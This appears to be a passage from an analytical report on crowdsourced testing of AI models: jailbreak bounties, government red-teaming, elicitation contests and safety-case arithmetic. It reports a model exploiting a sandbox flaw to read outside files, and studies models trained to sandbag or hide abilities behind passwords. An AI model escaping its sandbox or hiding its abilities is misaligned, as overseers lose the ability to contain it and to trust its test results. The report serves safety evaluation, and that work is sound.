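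The Decoder reports that OpenAI updated the safeguards several times afterwards, but that AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked. Outsiders therefore have only OpenAI's word that the repair works.

Testing of the next model, GPT-5.6, had similar results. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by Penligent, a security company, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch. OpenAI reproduced the attacks and dealt with them all before release, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. If every round of a search succeeds, there is no sign yet of diminishing returns, and a developer can't infer much from having fixed every jailbreak found so far.

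Yet FAR.AI's toolkit found no universal jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol a little later. The two results are compatible, because OpenAI had fixed the specific attacks that AISI reported, and the two groups used different requests and definitions. But the simplest explanation is that the experts were better at finding jailbreaks than the toolkit. For $14,000, one could hire an expert for 70 hours at $200 an hour, which is much longer than AISI needed in some rounds.

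None of this shows what share of the jailbreaks OpenAI's own staff had found. They may have found and fixed fifty before AISI started, which would be most of the total, or only two. OpenAI could settle this in a system card by listing separately what staff, contractors and government testers found, including the jailbreaks already fixed, and how many hours each group spent.

Some cards separate what different groups saw. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its own monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found no overtly malicious actions and no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). But an outside testing partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated this low in severity. Although the incident concerns the model's own behaviour and not a jailbreak, it shows why a second group is useful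 even when the first monitors a huge number of conversations. The partner had put the model in a situation that Anthropic's monitoring may never have covered.

### The first three days of Fable 5

After release, a model faces a far larger crowd than any competition can attract. If it has a million users a day, and one in a thousand spends an hour trying to break it, those users match the thousand hours of the Fable 5 bounty in a day.

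Anthropic had prepared for this by moving staff from other teams and doubling the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everybody. Access returned on 1 July.

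The order followed the Amazon researchers' bypass, but Anthropic said in its first statement, quoted by Willison (2026), that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Amazon is not a typical member of the crowd, because it offers Anthropic's models through its cloud service and is helping to draft the severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic doesn't say when the researchers began, so they may have needed less than three days or started before the launch.

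A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator also claimed publicly, soon after the launch, that he had got past the safeguards and obtained harmful material on cyber attacks and chemistry. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, Anthropic replied that his examples didn't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote without that qualification, in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, that the restriction on cyber attacks "was bypassed within days".

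Both sides can be right, because they count different things. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. The classifiers also block routine security work such as penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to break into its own systems. Anthropic expects to keep blocking this work until it has better ways to restrict access to people it can trust. A method that gets the model to do a harmless but blocked task is a bypass in Schneier's sense. Anthropic calls such a bypass minor, and in its view every jailbreak reported by the end of June was of this kind.

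The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier launch. A larger margin blocks more harmless requests, which should make it easier to find a bypass that unlocks nothing dangerous. A stricter safeguard can therefore produce more reported jailbreaks, so the number of reports is a poor measure of how well in-house testing went.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also said on 30 June that nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Experts had continued to test the model, but the public had been able to use it for only three of the 21 days since its launch, which makes the lack of a discovery less reassuring.

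### Claims that one method works on everything

If a single method worked on all the leading models, every developer's in-house testing would have missed the same weakness. The security firm HiddenLayer said its method got harmful answers from nearly every major model, including Gemini 2.5, Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o. Tangermann reports this claim in *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy*, relying on the firm's own write-up.

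Michael Fire, a researcher at Ben-Gurion University, and his co-author Lior Rokach told developers about another universal jailbreak. According to Futurism, some developers didn't respond and others said it fell outside their bounty programmes. A developer that considers a jailbreak out of scope may not count it, so bounty records can miss jailbreaks that outsiders have already reported.

FAR.AI ran the same attacks on four leading models from four developers. Hundreds of jailbreaks worked reliably on the two weakest models and none on the two strongest. Success on several well-known models is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on the best-defended ones. The transfer results from the agent contest also suggest this. The test doesn't rule out a method that works on all four, since FAR.AI covered only a representative set of attacks and held some back.

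### Failures make news

These cases may overrepresent successes, because a jailbreak three days after launch gets headlines, while nobody writes about a model that people tried and failed to break. This bias is hard to rule out for Fable 5's first days and for the claims of universal methods, because we don't know how many similar attempts failed.

It is weaker where testers chose their targets before they knew the results and then reported all of them. FAR.AI did this with four models, and two withstood its testing. One of those was Fable 5, but it had the new classifier by then, so we can't infer from its result how the June version would have done.

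AISI's record also has a denominator, since it covers every system whose safeguards the institute tested. The number of systems matters, however. If there were ten, the true share of comparable systems that could withstand AISI's experts might still be as high as 26%. With thirty, the limit would be about 10%. (AISI had studied more than thirty systems by then, but not all of them with every method.)

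The 12 defences in the retest were not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios. They had a reasonable excuse, since such designs suit only some tasks and make an agent noticeably less useful. But including three or four of them would have made the "12 out of 12" result less striking.

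Testers could deal with most of this by announcing in advance which systems they will attack and how many hours they will spend on each. Without a time limit, a team that never gives up can eventually report success against almost any system, so the only informative part of the result is how long it took.

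## Crowd searches for higher task performance

The searches described so far tried to get past safeguards, and most of them counted successes. In a search for higher task performance, only the best result matters. If a hundred people build software to help a model solve a set of problems and only one of them does better than the developer's own set-up, that one result can still show that the developer underestimated the model.

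*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two cases in which a later team raised the published success rates on computer security tests. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 originally reported success rates of 5% on one class of memory flaw and 24% on another. Google's Project Zero team raised these to 100% and 76% by changing the scaffold. On another set of tests, GPT-4o's published success rate was at most 40%, and a team that included Petrov and Volkov raised it to 92% in five weeks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), third parties have reportedly also used scaffolding to get more cyber ability out of some models than testers had measured before release.

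### AI agents in two hacking contests

Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research wanted to know whether open contests could help close this gap. In March 2025 they ran AI tracks at two "capture the flag" contests, where teams crack codes or break into practice systems to find hidden strings.

The AI vs. Humans contest ran for 48 hours, with 20 challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. Of the 403 teams that registered, 152 human teams and six AI teams solved at least one challenge. Cyber Apocalypse, an annual contest with 62 challenges, followed a week later. It drew registrations from 8,129 human teams, but only two AI teams entered, with four agents in total.

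| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAI | a security start-up | 19 of 20, rank 20 | 20 of 62, rank 859 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 of 20, rank 21 | 5 of 62, rank 2,496 |
| FCT | a leading AI developer | 19 of 20, rank 30 | |
| Imperturbable | an individual | 19 of 20, rank 33 | |
| Cyagent | researchers | 18 of 20, rank 34 | |
| Project S1ngularity | an individual | 14 of 20, rank 65 | |
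| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 of 20, rank 66 | 2 of 62, rank 3,199 |
| Aider | Palisade | | 3 of 62, rank 2,953 |

(An earlier account by the co-organiser, Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), counts eight AI teams, five of them with 19 solves.)

In the AI vs. Humans contest, Palisade's own Claude Code entry solved as many challenges as the best outside agent and finished one place behind it, so the outside entries didn't raise the best score. Claude Code is a commercial coding agent, and Palisade had added only instructions for this kind of contest. A comparison with React&Plan, an agent Palisade had developed earlier, gives more support to Petrov and Volkov's claim that the results highlight the power of crowdsourcing. If Palisade had relied on React&Plan alone, the outside entries would have revealed an elicitation gap of five challenges.

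The challenges were probably too easy to separate the good agents. Palisade had chosen the difficulty so that React&Plan would solve about half, but it solved 70%. According to Hack The Box, only one challenge defeated every AI team, while 19 human teams solved all 20. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their agent and Imperturbable's had spent 17, yet both agents solved 19. A harder contest might have shown how much the extra development time helped.

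Cyber Apocalypse was harder, and CAI solved 20 challenges there, compared with five for Palisade's best agent. About two-thirds of the challenges required working with remote machines, which Palisade's software wasn't designed to do. If CAI's successes were spread evenly, it solved about seven of the roughly 21 other challenges, compared with Palisade's five. That one missing capability may therefore explain most of the difference. This is a reasonable argument for inviting outsiders, since an independent team is unlikely to have the same gap in its software.

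The rankings also depend on which teams are counted. At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI finished in about the top 10% of registered teams, but only in about the top 21% of teams that solved at least one challenge.

A developer can also get this kind of comparison without a bounty. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes how the company quietly entered Claude in contests designed for people. Claude often finished in the top quarter but did worse than the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

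### Elicitation bounties

Petrov and Volkov propose "elicitation bounties", which would pay whoever gets the best performance out of a model on a given task. Hundreds of hacking contests take place each year, so organisers would often only need to add an AI track and some prize money. The results can also be compared with human performance. From the Cyber Apocalypse data, for example, they estimate that the agents could solve half of the challenges that took a median participant about an hour. An AI developer could use such a contest as a cheap check on its own tests, which depend on one team's assumptions.

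The $7,500 prize pool understates the cost of the search. Even if CAI had won all of it, its developers would have earned only $15 an hour, so the entrants bore most of the cost themselves. Recruiting was also difficult. Petrov and Volkov invited 14 teams, and only two accepted. None of the nine security start-ups they invited did, perhaps because they already had customers or could prove themselves in ordinary bug bounties. The other outside entrants, including CAI, volunteered.

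In late 2024, AISI instead offered to buy or license scaffolds that improve performance on planning, coding and similar tasks, and to pay for new tests of what autonomous systems can do. It extended the deadline because so many people were interested. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development for the tests, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a typical successful submission. At that hourly rate, CAI's 500 hours would have cost £50,000 to £100,000.

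A scaffold AISI buys can stay useful for longer than a contest result, which only shows what one agent did with the models available on the weekend of the contest. AISI asked for scaffolds that would run on Inspect, its testing platform, so it could try them on later models, including unreleased ones.

But a scaffold that works well for one model may work badly for another. AISI says that elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, and it designed a protocol for elicitation experiments to address this. Researchers set a baseline, run a pilot study and keep the test problems out of the data they use for tuning. They also look for glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and report methods that didn't work so that colleagues don't have to try them again. Following these steps might have revealed Palisade's problem with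 remote machines, but it can't give a team ideas that none of its members have had.

### ARC Prize and the same models with better software

The ARC Prize has drawn many more entrants than Palisade's contests, though its purpose is to advance AI rather than to find dangerous abilities. Its ARC-AGI-2 test consists of puzzles with coloured grids. A solver sees a few examples of a transformation, must work out the rule, and gets two guesses at applying it to a new grid.

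In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, according to ARC Prize (2025). The winner solved 24.0% of the puzzles at $0.20 each, and the next four teams scored 16.5%, 12.6%, 6.7% and 6.5%. If ARC Prize had admitted a random half of the teams, the best score would have been 18% or 19% on average, and with a random quarter it would have been about 13%. Each doubling of the field therefore raised the average best score by five or six points, nearly all of it because a larger field was more likely to include one of the top three teams.

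This calculation assumes the teams worked independently, but they didn't. The winning entry combined an improved version of the runner-up's approach with parts based on a small model that another entrant had described in a prize-winning paper. ARC Prize winners publish their code, so later entrants can build on it. Participants in a jailbreak bounty who have signed an NDA can't share their methods this way, so having many participants probably helps their search less.

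People working outside this contest got the highest scores by building software around the leading commercial models. In February 2026, ARC Prize announced that a system by Johan Land, an independent developer, had solved 72.9% of a hidden set of 120 puzzles, the highest verified score at the time. The table compares this system with the underlying models run on their own, using figures from ARC Prize and *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026).

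| System | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with software by Poetiq | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| Land's system, using GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5 | 72.9% | $38.99 |

(Land's abstract lists the 54.0% as the score of a standalone model, but it belongs to Poetiq's system.)

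Land's system produces up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle. Some come from a text version of the puzzle, some from a picture of it, and some from a program that a model writes to perform the transformation. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates, with their reasoning, and choose the final two guesses. They don't just take the most common answer, because the models often make the same mistake on hard puzzles.

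The system scored 20 points higher than plain GPT-5.2 at about 20 times the cost. Over 120 puzzles, it solved about 24 more for an extra $4,450, or $185 per additional puzzle. In Land's own run on the public puzzles, 84% of the calls to GPT-5.2 failed, and he suspects that similar failures raised the cost of the official run.

Most of the gain probably came from making many varied attempts rather than from using judges to choose among them. On the public puzzles, the judges' choices solved only seven more of the 167 test grids than a majority vote would have, about 4 points. A developer could therefore have found much of this ability by spending more on each puzzle. But Land still had to discover which kinds of variety helped, which wasn't obvious. For example, slightly distorted pictures worked better than exact ones, and giving the models a fixed reasoning plan made their answers worse.

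Adding software doesn't always improve performance. ARC Prize (2026) describes a prize-winning entry in the ARC-AGI-3 contest that did best with all of its extra software switched off.

Land says that newer models had already narrowed the gap by the time he published, at a fraction of his cost. Outside software can thus give an early view of what the next models will do by themselves, and AISI hopes to use elicitation for such forecasts. A more immediate concern for a developer deciding whether to release a model is that someone with a few thousand dollars might get the performance of next year's models from it today.

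### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The puzzles in ARC-AGI-3 are small games whose rules the player has to discover. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the same hidden games with two different scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, and the model scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other.

Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models. From one move to the next, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at several reasoning settings, including these four (costs rounded to the nearest $1,000):

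| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning set to "none" than in the Standard harness with reasoning set to the maximum. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every setting, unlike Land's software. Astra mostly needed a better memory to play these games, but a tester who had only the Standard results might have concluded that it needed a lot of expensive reasoning.

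The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer can get. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol had used the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, so the model itself still improved hugely. The 99.9% is more relevant to somebody worried about underestimating a dangerous ability.

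OpenAI had found the same effect on Sol two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), retaining the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI measured these scores itself, but ARC Prize's results for Astra make them plausible.

Here the developer got more out of the model than the outside testers. OpenAI's staff knew how they had trained the model and which settings their products used. Outsiders also contributed. OpenAI says ARC Prize's published analysis of an earlier model's failures prompted the company to look more closely.

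Other outsiders may have caught up. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, says it scored 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This claim needs independent confirmation because Strands Agents has a product to promote, and the two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games.

### Abilities that prompts may miss

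Better software can help only if somebody tries a prompt that gets the model to show the ability. Researchers study cases where this may not happen by training models to hide an ability, so that they know what a tester should find.

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning the models (training them a little further on selected examples).

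Training on a few correct examples was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. A single example could be enough on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one subject often recovered hidden performance on others. Poor examples recovered less, no matter how many were used.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way of telling which of the model's own answers are correct. This recovered most of the ability to write code but did badly on mathematics, because the locked model produced hardly any correct answers for the training to reward. The same could happen with a dangerous ability beyond what human experts can demonstrate, because nobody could write examples to train on instead.

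These experiments don't show that prompts would have failed. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models are poorly suited to testing prompts because they made no special effort to protect the models against jailbreaks.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives a better comparison. Researchers from AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability. The other three were harmless, but two of them had odd habits, such as using double negatives, that might look suspicious. The second team had to work out which models were hiding an ability.

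They spent 160 person-hours prompting the models, reading transcripts and looking for signs of deception in the models' internal activity, without training the models, and were right about only one of the five. They called all three harmless models suspicious and recommended Cedar, one of the two hiding models, as the only one fit for release. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they were right about two of the five.

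| | Cedar | Oak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it hid | ability on many kinds of task | skill at hacking challenges |
| What unlocked it | a string of reserved symbols | a small change in how the prompt laid out the list of tools |
| Effect of prompting | less improvement than in some harmless models | 8 points |
| Effect of training on one correct example | full recovery | about 35 points |

The team ran out of time during the game and got its result for training Oak afterwards. The password raised Oak's score by only 13 points, so much of the 35-point gain from training can't have been the ability that the other team had hidden. Training also raised the scores of some harmless models by 10 points. Training is therefore a poor way to detect hidden ability, but this flaw matters less to a tester who only wants to know how well the model can perform.

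By the same measure, the best prompts recovered 8 of Oak's 13 hidden points. But unrelated prompts, even Bible verses, could also raise the scores of harmless models, so the team could not reliably tell which gains were meaningful.

The evidence that training can reveal hidden abilities is promising but narrow. In the main game, Taylor and colleagues tested only two models that hid abilities, both built from the same Llama model. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for other reasons. Training on examples from other tasks worked on Cedar but is less useful against a model like Oak, which hides only one skill, so a tester would have to suspect that skill before training could reveal it.

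### Would a crowd have found the passwords?

A few specialists failed to unlock Cedar with prompts, but several hundred people might have done better. They would have needed a prompt that got around the lock, because they had almost no chance of guessing the password. Even a password of eight random lowercase letters has about 209 billion possibilities. If all 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest had been different guesses at such a password, the chance that one was correct would have been less than 1 in 100,000.

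Oak's password was two-space indentation in the list of tools, where four spaces were usual. Somebody writing a new scaffold might choose two spaces for no particular reason and unlock the model by accident. A few dozen independently written scaffolds could well include one like that, while thousands of people typing prompts into the same fixed scaffold would never change the spacing. An open contest for scaffolds therefore seems more likely to reveal this kind of hidden ability than a larger contest for prompts.

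Nobody seems to have tested this, but Taylor and colleagues have released their models. An organiser could lock similar models with new passwords, give one group of entrants only a chat window and let another build scaffolds, and compare how much of the hidden ability each group recovered.

### Prompts for outsiders, training for developers

Crowds can usually only prompt the leading commercial models, whereas developers can also train them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's commitment to fine-tune models on the ability it is testing and to match the resources of a relevant attacker. It also calls for more detail, including how much computing power goes into the fine-tuning. Without such figures, outsiders can't judge how thorough the fine-tuning was.

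Outsiders can train models that developers have released for download. The best ARC Prize entries of 2025 did this, adapting their models to each new puzzle, but they scored 24%, while an unmodified GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9% on a comparable set. So the models the public has full access to are weaker than the ones developers restrict.

A developer's access to its model doesn't replace the crowd's ideas. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model on a task doesn't show how much the model would gain from tools or a scaffold. A developer could combine the two approaches by training its model to use the best scaffolds that outsiders have built. Land and the ARC Prize winners have published code that a developer could start from.

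## What a developer can claim after a competition or a quiet bounty

In a statement about access to Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that nobody had sent it even a narrow jailbreak that was concerning and led to a harmful result. It also described the model's risks as comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. Anthropic based that view on several layers of defence, including monitoring, but it is tempting to shorten the argument to "outsiders searched hard and found no serious bypass, so the risk is low". The short version needs at least six premises:

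1. The searchers were at least as skilled, patient and motivated as the attackers of concern.
2. People who found a bypass reported it.
3. They tested the system that attackers can reach.
4. The questions they had to get answered included the dangerous cases.
5. The grading would have recognised a serious bypass, including a partial one.
6. The result still holds after the model, its safeguards or the known attacks change.

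Even if all six are true, they only set an upper limit on how easy a bypass is to find. A thousand hours of testing that find no universal jailbreak are still compatible with a rate of one per 330 hours. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what an attacker could do with a universal jailbreak.

### Searchers, attackers and unreported finds

Whether entrants resemble the attackers depends on which attackers the developer has in mind. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) considers only novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. Its hypothetical developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them large bonuses for success and makes sure they own no shares in the company. It drops contractors who do much worse than the rest, and runs a bounty to bring in a wider range of people.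 People recruited in these ways are probably better at jailbreaking than most novices.

Bounty participants are a poor stand-in for stronger attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a separate threshold for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. For that threshold, the company recommends a strong argument that even a well-resourced team, such as a programme with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. A bounty with a top reward of $35,000 is weak evidence of what such a team could do. Some people who misuse models have organisations behind them. According to WDBO, Anthropic found misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by spyware vendors and by state-sponsored groups spreading propaganda, among others. These groups may be bad at jailbreaking, but a bounty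 that nobody wins is not evidence that they are.

Unreported finds weaken the result. If only half of the people who find a universal jailbreak report it, a thousand hours without a report are compatible with a rate as high as one find per 170 hours, instead of one per 330. Nobody knows the real share, and it may be lowest for the best finds, because those are worth most to a buyer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's own warning that researchers without a legitimate, well-paid channel may sell on the black market. The developer that Clymer and colleagues describe would buy jailbreaks there whenever the price fell below what a novice might pay.

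Many people who find a jailbreak have no obvious place to report it. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no channel for reports and only 18% explicitly mentioned AI risks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI (then xAI) about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced guidance on a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. He and Gleave say that a researcher outside the bounties has no safe way to report such a jailbreak to any developer. This seems slightly too strong for Anthropic, which lists an email address for users to report jailbreaks, although reports sent there may go unanswered.

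A developer can check better than outsiders can whether bounty participants submit the jailbreaks they find. Anthropic's participants work on a special copy of the live model, so the company could search their conversations for successes that nobody submitted. The search would miss anyone who developed an attack there, stopped short of a full success, and completed it from an ordinary account.

### The right system, questions and grades

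The special copy also helps support the premise that people tested the deployed system. But there may be ways to reach the model other than through the public product.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. Outside vendors, many of which lacked adequate screening, had vetted the about 50,000 people with access. The setting that turned off the blocking also turned off the logging. Anthropic later had a model review every human message from the period. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all of them from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the 62 that were neither, plus 30 of the red-teaming ones, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

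Anthropic's bounty was running for nearly all of those eleven months. Participants attacked the guarded version, so they could not have discovered the unguarded one however long they worked. Anthropic has since changed its assessment of the risk its models posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", and says that finding this gap makes it more likely that there are others.

A test can also make an attack look easier than it would be in real use. For example, a developer may not want to ban red-teamers' accounts, since they would then spend less time searching. Clymer and colleagues would let them continue, tell them when they would have been banned, and add to their recorded time the time a real attacker would have lost to the ban. A separate team would measure that time by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

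The standing bounties for universal jailbreaks cover only biology. Someone who needs help with a single step can use a narrow jailbreak, which might earn little or no bounty. Clymer and colleagues say their argument is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests. If there are many routes to a harm, they suggest testing the requests that should be easiest to get answered, such as requests for the malware that looks most like ordinary software. If nobody can get those answered, the harder requests are probably safe too. The gap is even bigger at Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, which, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, explicitly exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. A lack of reports to those programmes therefore isn't evidence that their models resist jailbreaks.

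Grading may be the easiest premise for a developer to get wrong in its own favour. Anthropic's statement on Fable 5 depends on the words "concerning" and "harmful", and Anthropic decided what those words covered. The company acknowledges that the industry has no agreed framework for severity, and its own scale is still a draft.

Clymer and colleagues avoid a single cut-off. Graders give each answer a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model), and partial answers add to the estimated risk. They also compare three ways of handling submissions:

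- Penalise each wrong answer heavily, as reality would. This is the most realistic, but it assumes that the red-teamers don't already know the answers.
- Allow repeated submissions without penalty, perhaps one every five minutes. They chose this for their main example.
- Tell red-teamers what the right answer contains, so that they know when the model is wrong. This makes the task easiest, so a clean result would be the most reassuring.

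A bounty that reports only "no universal jailbreaks" leaves out which of these it used.

### After the next update

A clean result applies to the versions that people attacked. If a developer changes the safeguards two-thirds of the way through a thousand-hour search, only the last 333 hours test the new version, and on their own they don't rule out a rate of one find per 110 hours. Most updates presumably don't weaken the safeguards, so the earlier hours are still some evidence about the new version. But some updates do weaken them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards on one of its public models this year.

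New attacks can also appear while the system stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* therefore include a plan for regular reassessment. Anthropic's bounty never closes, an advantage over a contest that ends after a month. The company publishes its Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every model, but it has committed to a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable one.

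### From hours of searching to days of delay

A bounty result becomes more useful as part of a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, uses the UK Ministry of Defence's definition of a safety case: "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The developer may argue that the model can't do the dangerous thing (an inability case), or concede that it can and argue that the safeguards will stop people from using that ability (a control case). A jailbreak bounty is relevant only to a control case.

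AISI's principles set out the steps for the part about safeguards. The developer states what its safeguards must prevent and whom they must stop, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence, plans the reassessments and then writes down why all this is enough. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence, for example through a bounty platform, or to assess the evidence the developer gathered.

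Clymer and colleagues show how such evidence could produce a number. Each red-teamer's record gives a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent getting past the safeguards. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and could use Q of them a day from an unguarded model. The work then takes r/Q days. If getting past the safeguards for those r answers takes an extra E(r) days, he reaches the same chance of success later:

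p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

The delay reduces risk because attackers give up. Experts estimate how long attackers persist, how many try each year and how much damage a successful attack would do. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a harmful project takes 60 days without AI and 20 days with an unguarded model that supplies 100 answers. Half of the people still working on it give up every 20 days, and a working day is eight hours.

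| Situation | Days needed | Share of attackers who finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI model | 60 | 12.5% |
| Unguarded model, or a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy | 20 | 50% |
| A universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find | 25 | 42% |
| No universal jailbreak, and each answer takes two hours to extract | 45 | 21% |
| Nothing found in 1,000 hours, at the worst rate this allows | 62 on average | 20% |

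Making a jailbreak take a full working week to find protects people very little here, because five days is short compared with the rest of the project. Requiring two hours of effort for each answer protects them much more.

The last row contains a trap. At one find per 333 hours, the search takes about 42 days on average, which is more than the 40 days that the model saves. It seems to follow that no attacker gains anything. But search times vary, and some people get lucky in the first week. If finds occur at a constant rate, 20% of attackers finish, compared with 12.5% without AI. Putting the 62-day average straight into the calculation would give 12% and hide the extra risk. Clymer and colleagues treat E(r) as a random quantity, which avoids this mistake. (The true share would be a bit higher than 20%, since someone whose search dragged on could go back to working without AI.)

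Even on this pessimistic reading, the safeguards remove about four-fifths of the risk that the unguarded model would add. That is a much better claim than "nobody broke it", and anyone who disagrees can dispute the inputs. The reduction also depends heavily on secrecy, because the share returns to 50% if somebody publishes a working universal jailbreak.

A novice with $30,000 could hire an expert for 150 hours at $200 an hour. If experts find one jailbreak per 333 hours on average, the hired expert would have a 36% chance of success, so a thousand hours of searching without a find don't rule out a jailbreak that a novice could afford.

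Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They say some of its assumptions are false, but a developer can choose conservative versions of them. They also use the model to decide how fast a developer must react. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats the safeguards, and three months pass before the risk crosses the acceptable level. A developer that fixes the problem or restricts access within one month would be in time, though a month would be far too long if an attacker could do the damage in a few days.

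Anthropic's policy is less quantitative. It calls for a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and it lists bounties, red teaming and threat intelligence as ways to keep assessing jailbreaks. In a May 2025 document on its safeguards, Anthropic said that its bounty and other red teaming had revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and that it had effective remedies for all of them. Its February 2026 Risk Report has a section on how available universal jailbreaks are and how they get fixed. So Anthropic mostly uses its bounty to argue that jailbreaks are hard to produce and quick to fix. Finding one more jailbreak would not refute that argument, as it would a claim that none exist.

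Anthropic's own chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. The policy requires outside review only for heavily redacted reports on models that can automate AI research, or when the company's oversight trust asks for it. For models at that level, Anthropic also plans to improve its internal red teaming until it is better at finding potential jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. The goal suggests that Anthropic doesn't think its staff can do this yet. To show that it had succeeded, it would have to compare what the two groups found.

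### Should the search be open?

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and AI Security Institute (AISI) addressed this question in a joint post, *From bugs to bypasses*. Professional Security notes that their advice draws on AISI's experience judging Gray Swan's agent contest. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they broadly welcomed public programmes because these could keep safeguards up to date after release and encourage people to report what they find. They also warned that sorting the reports could be a lot of work and that having a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer. They included how open such a programme should be among the questions for further research.

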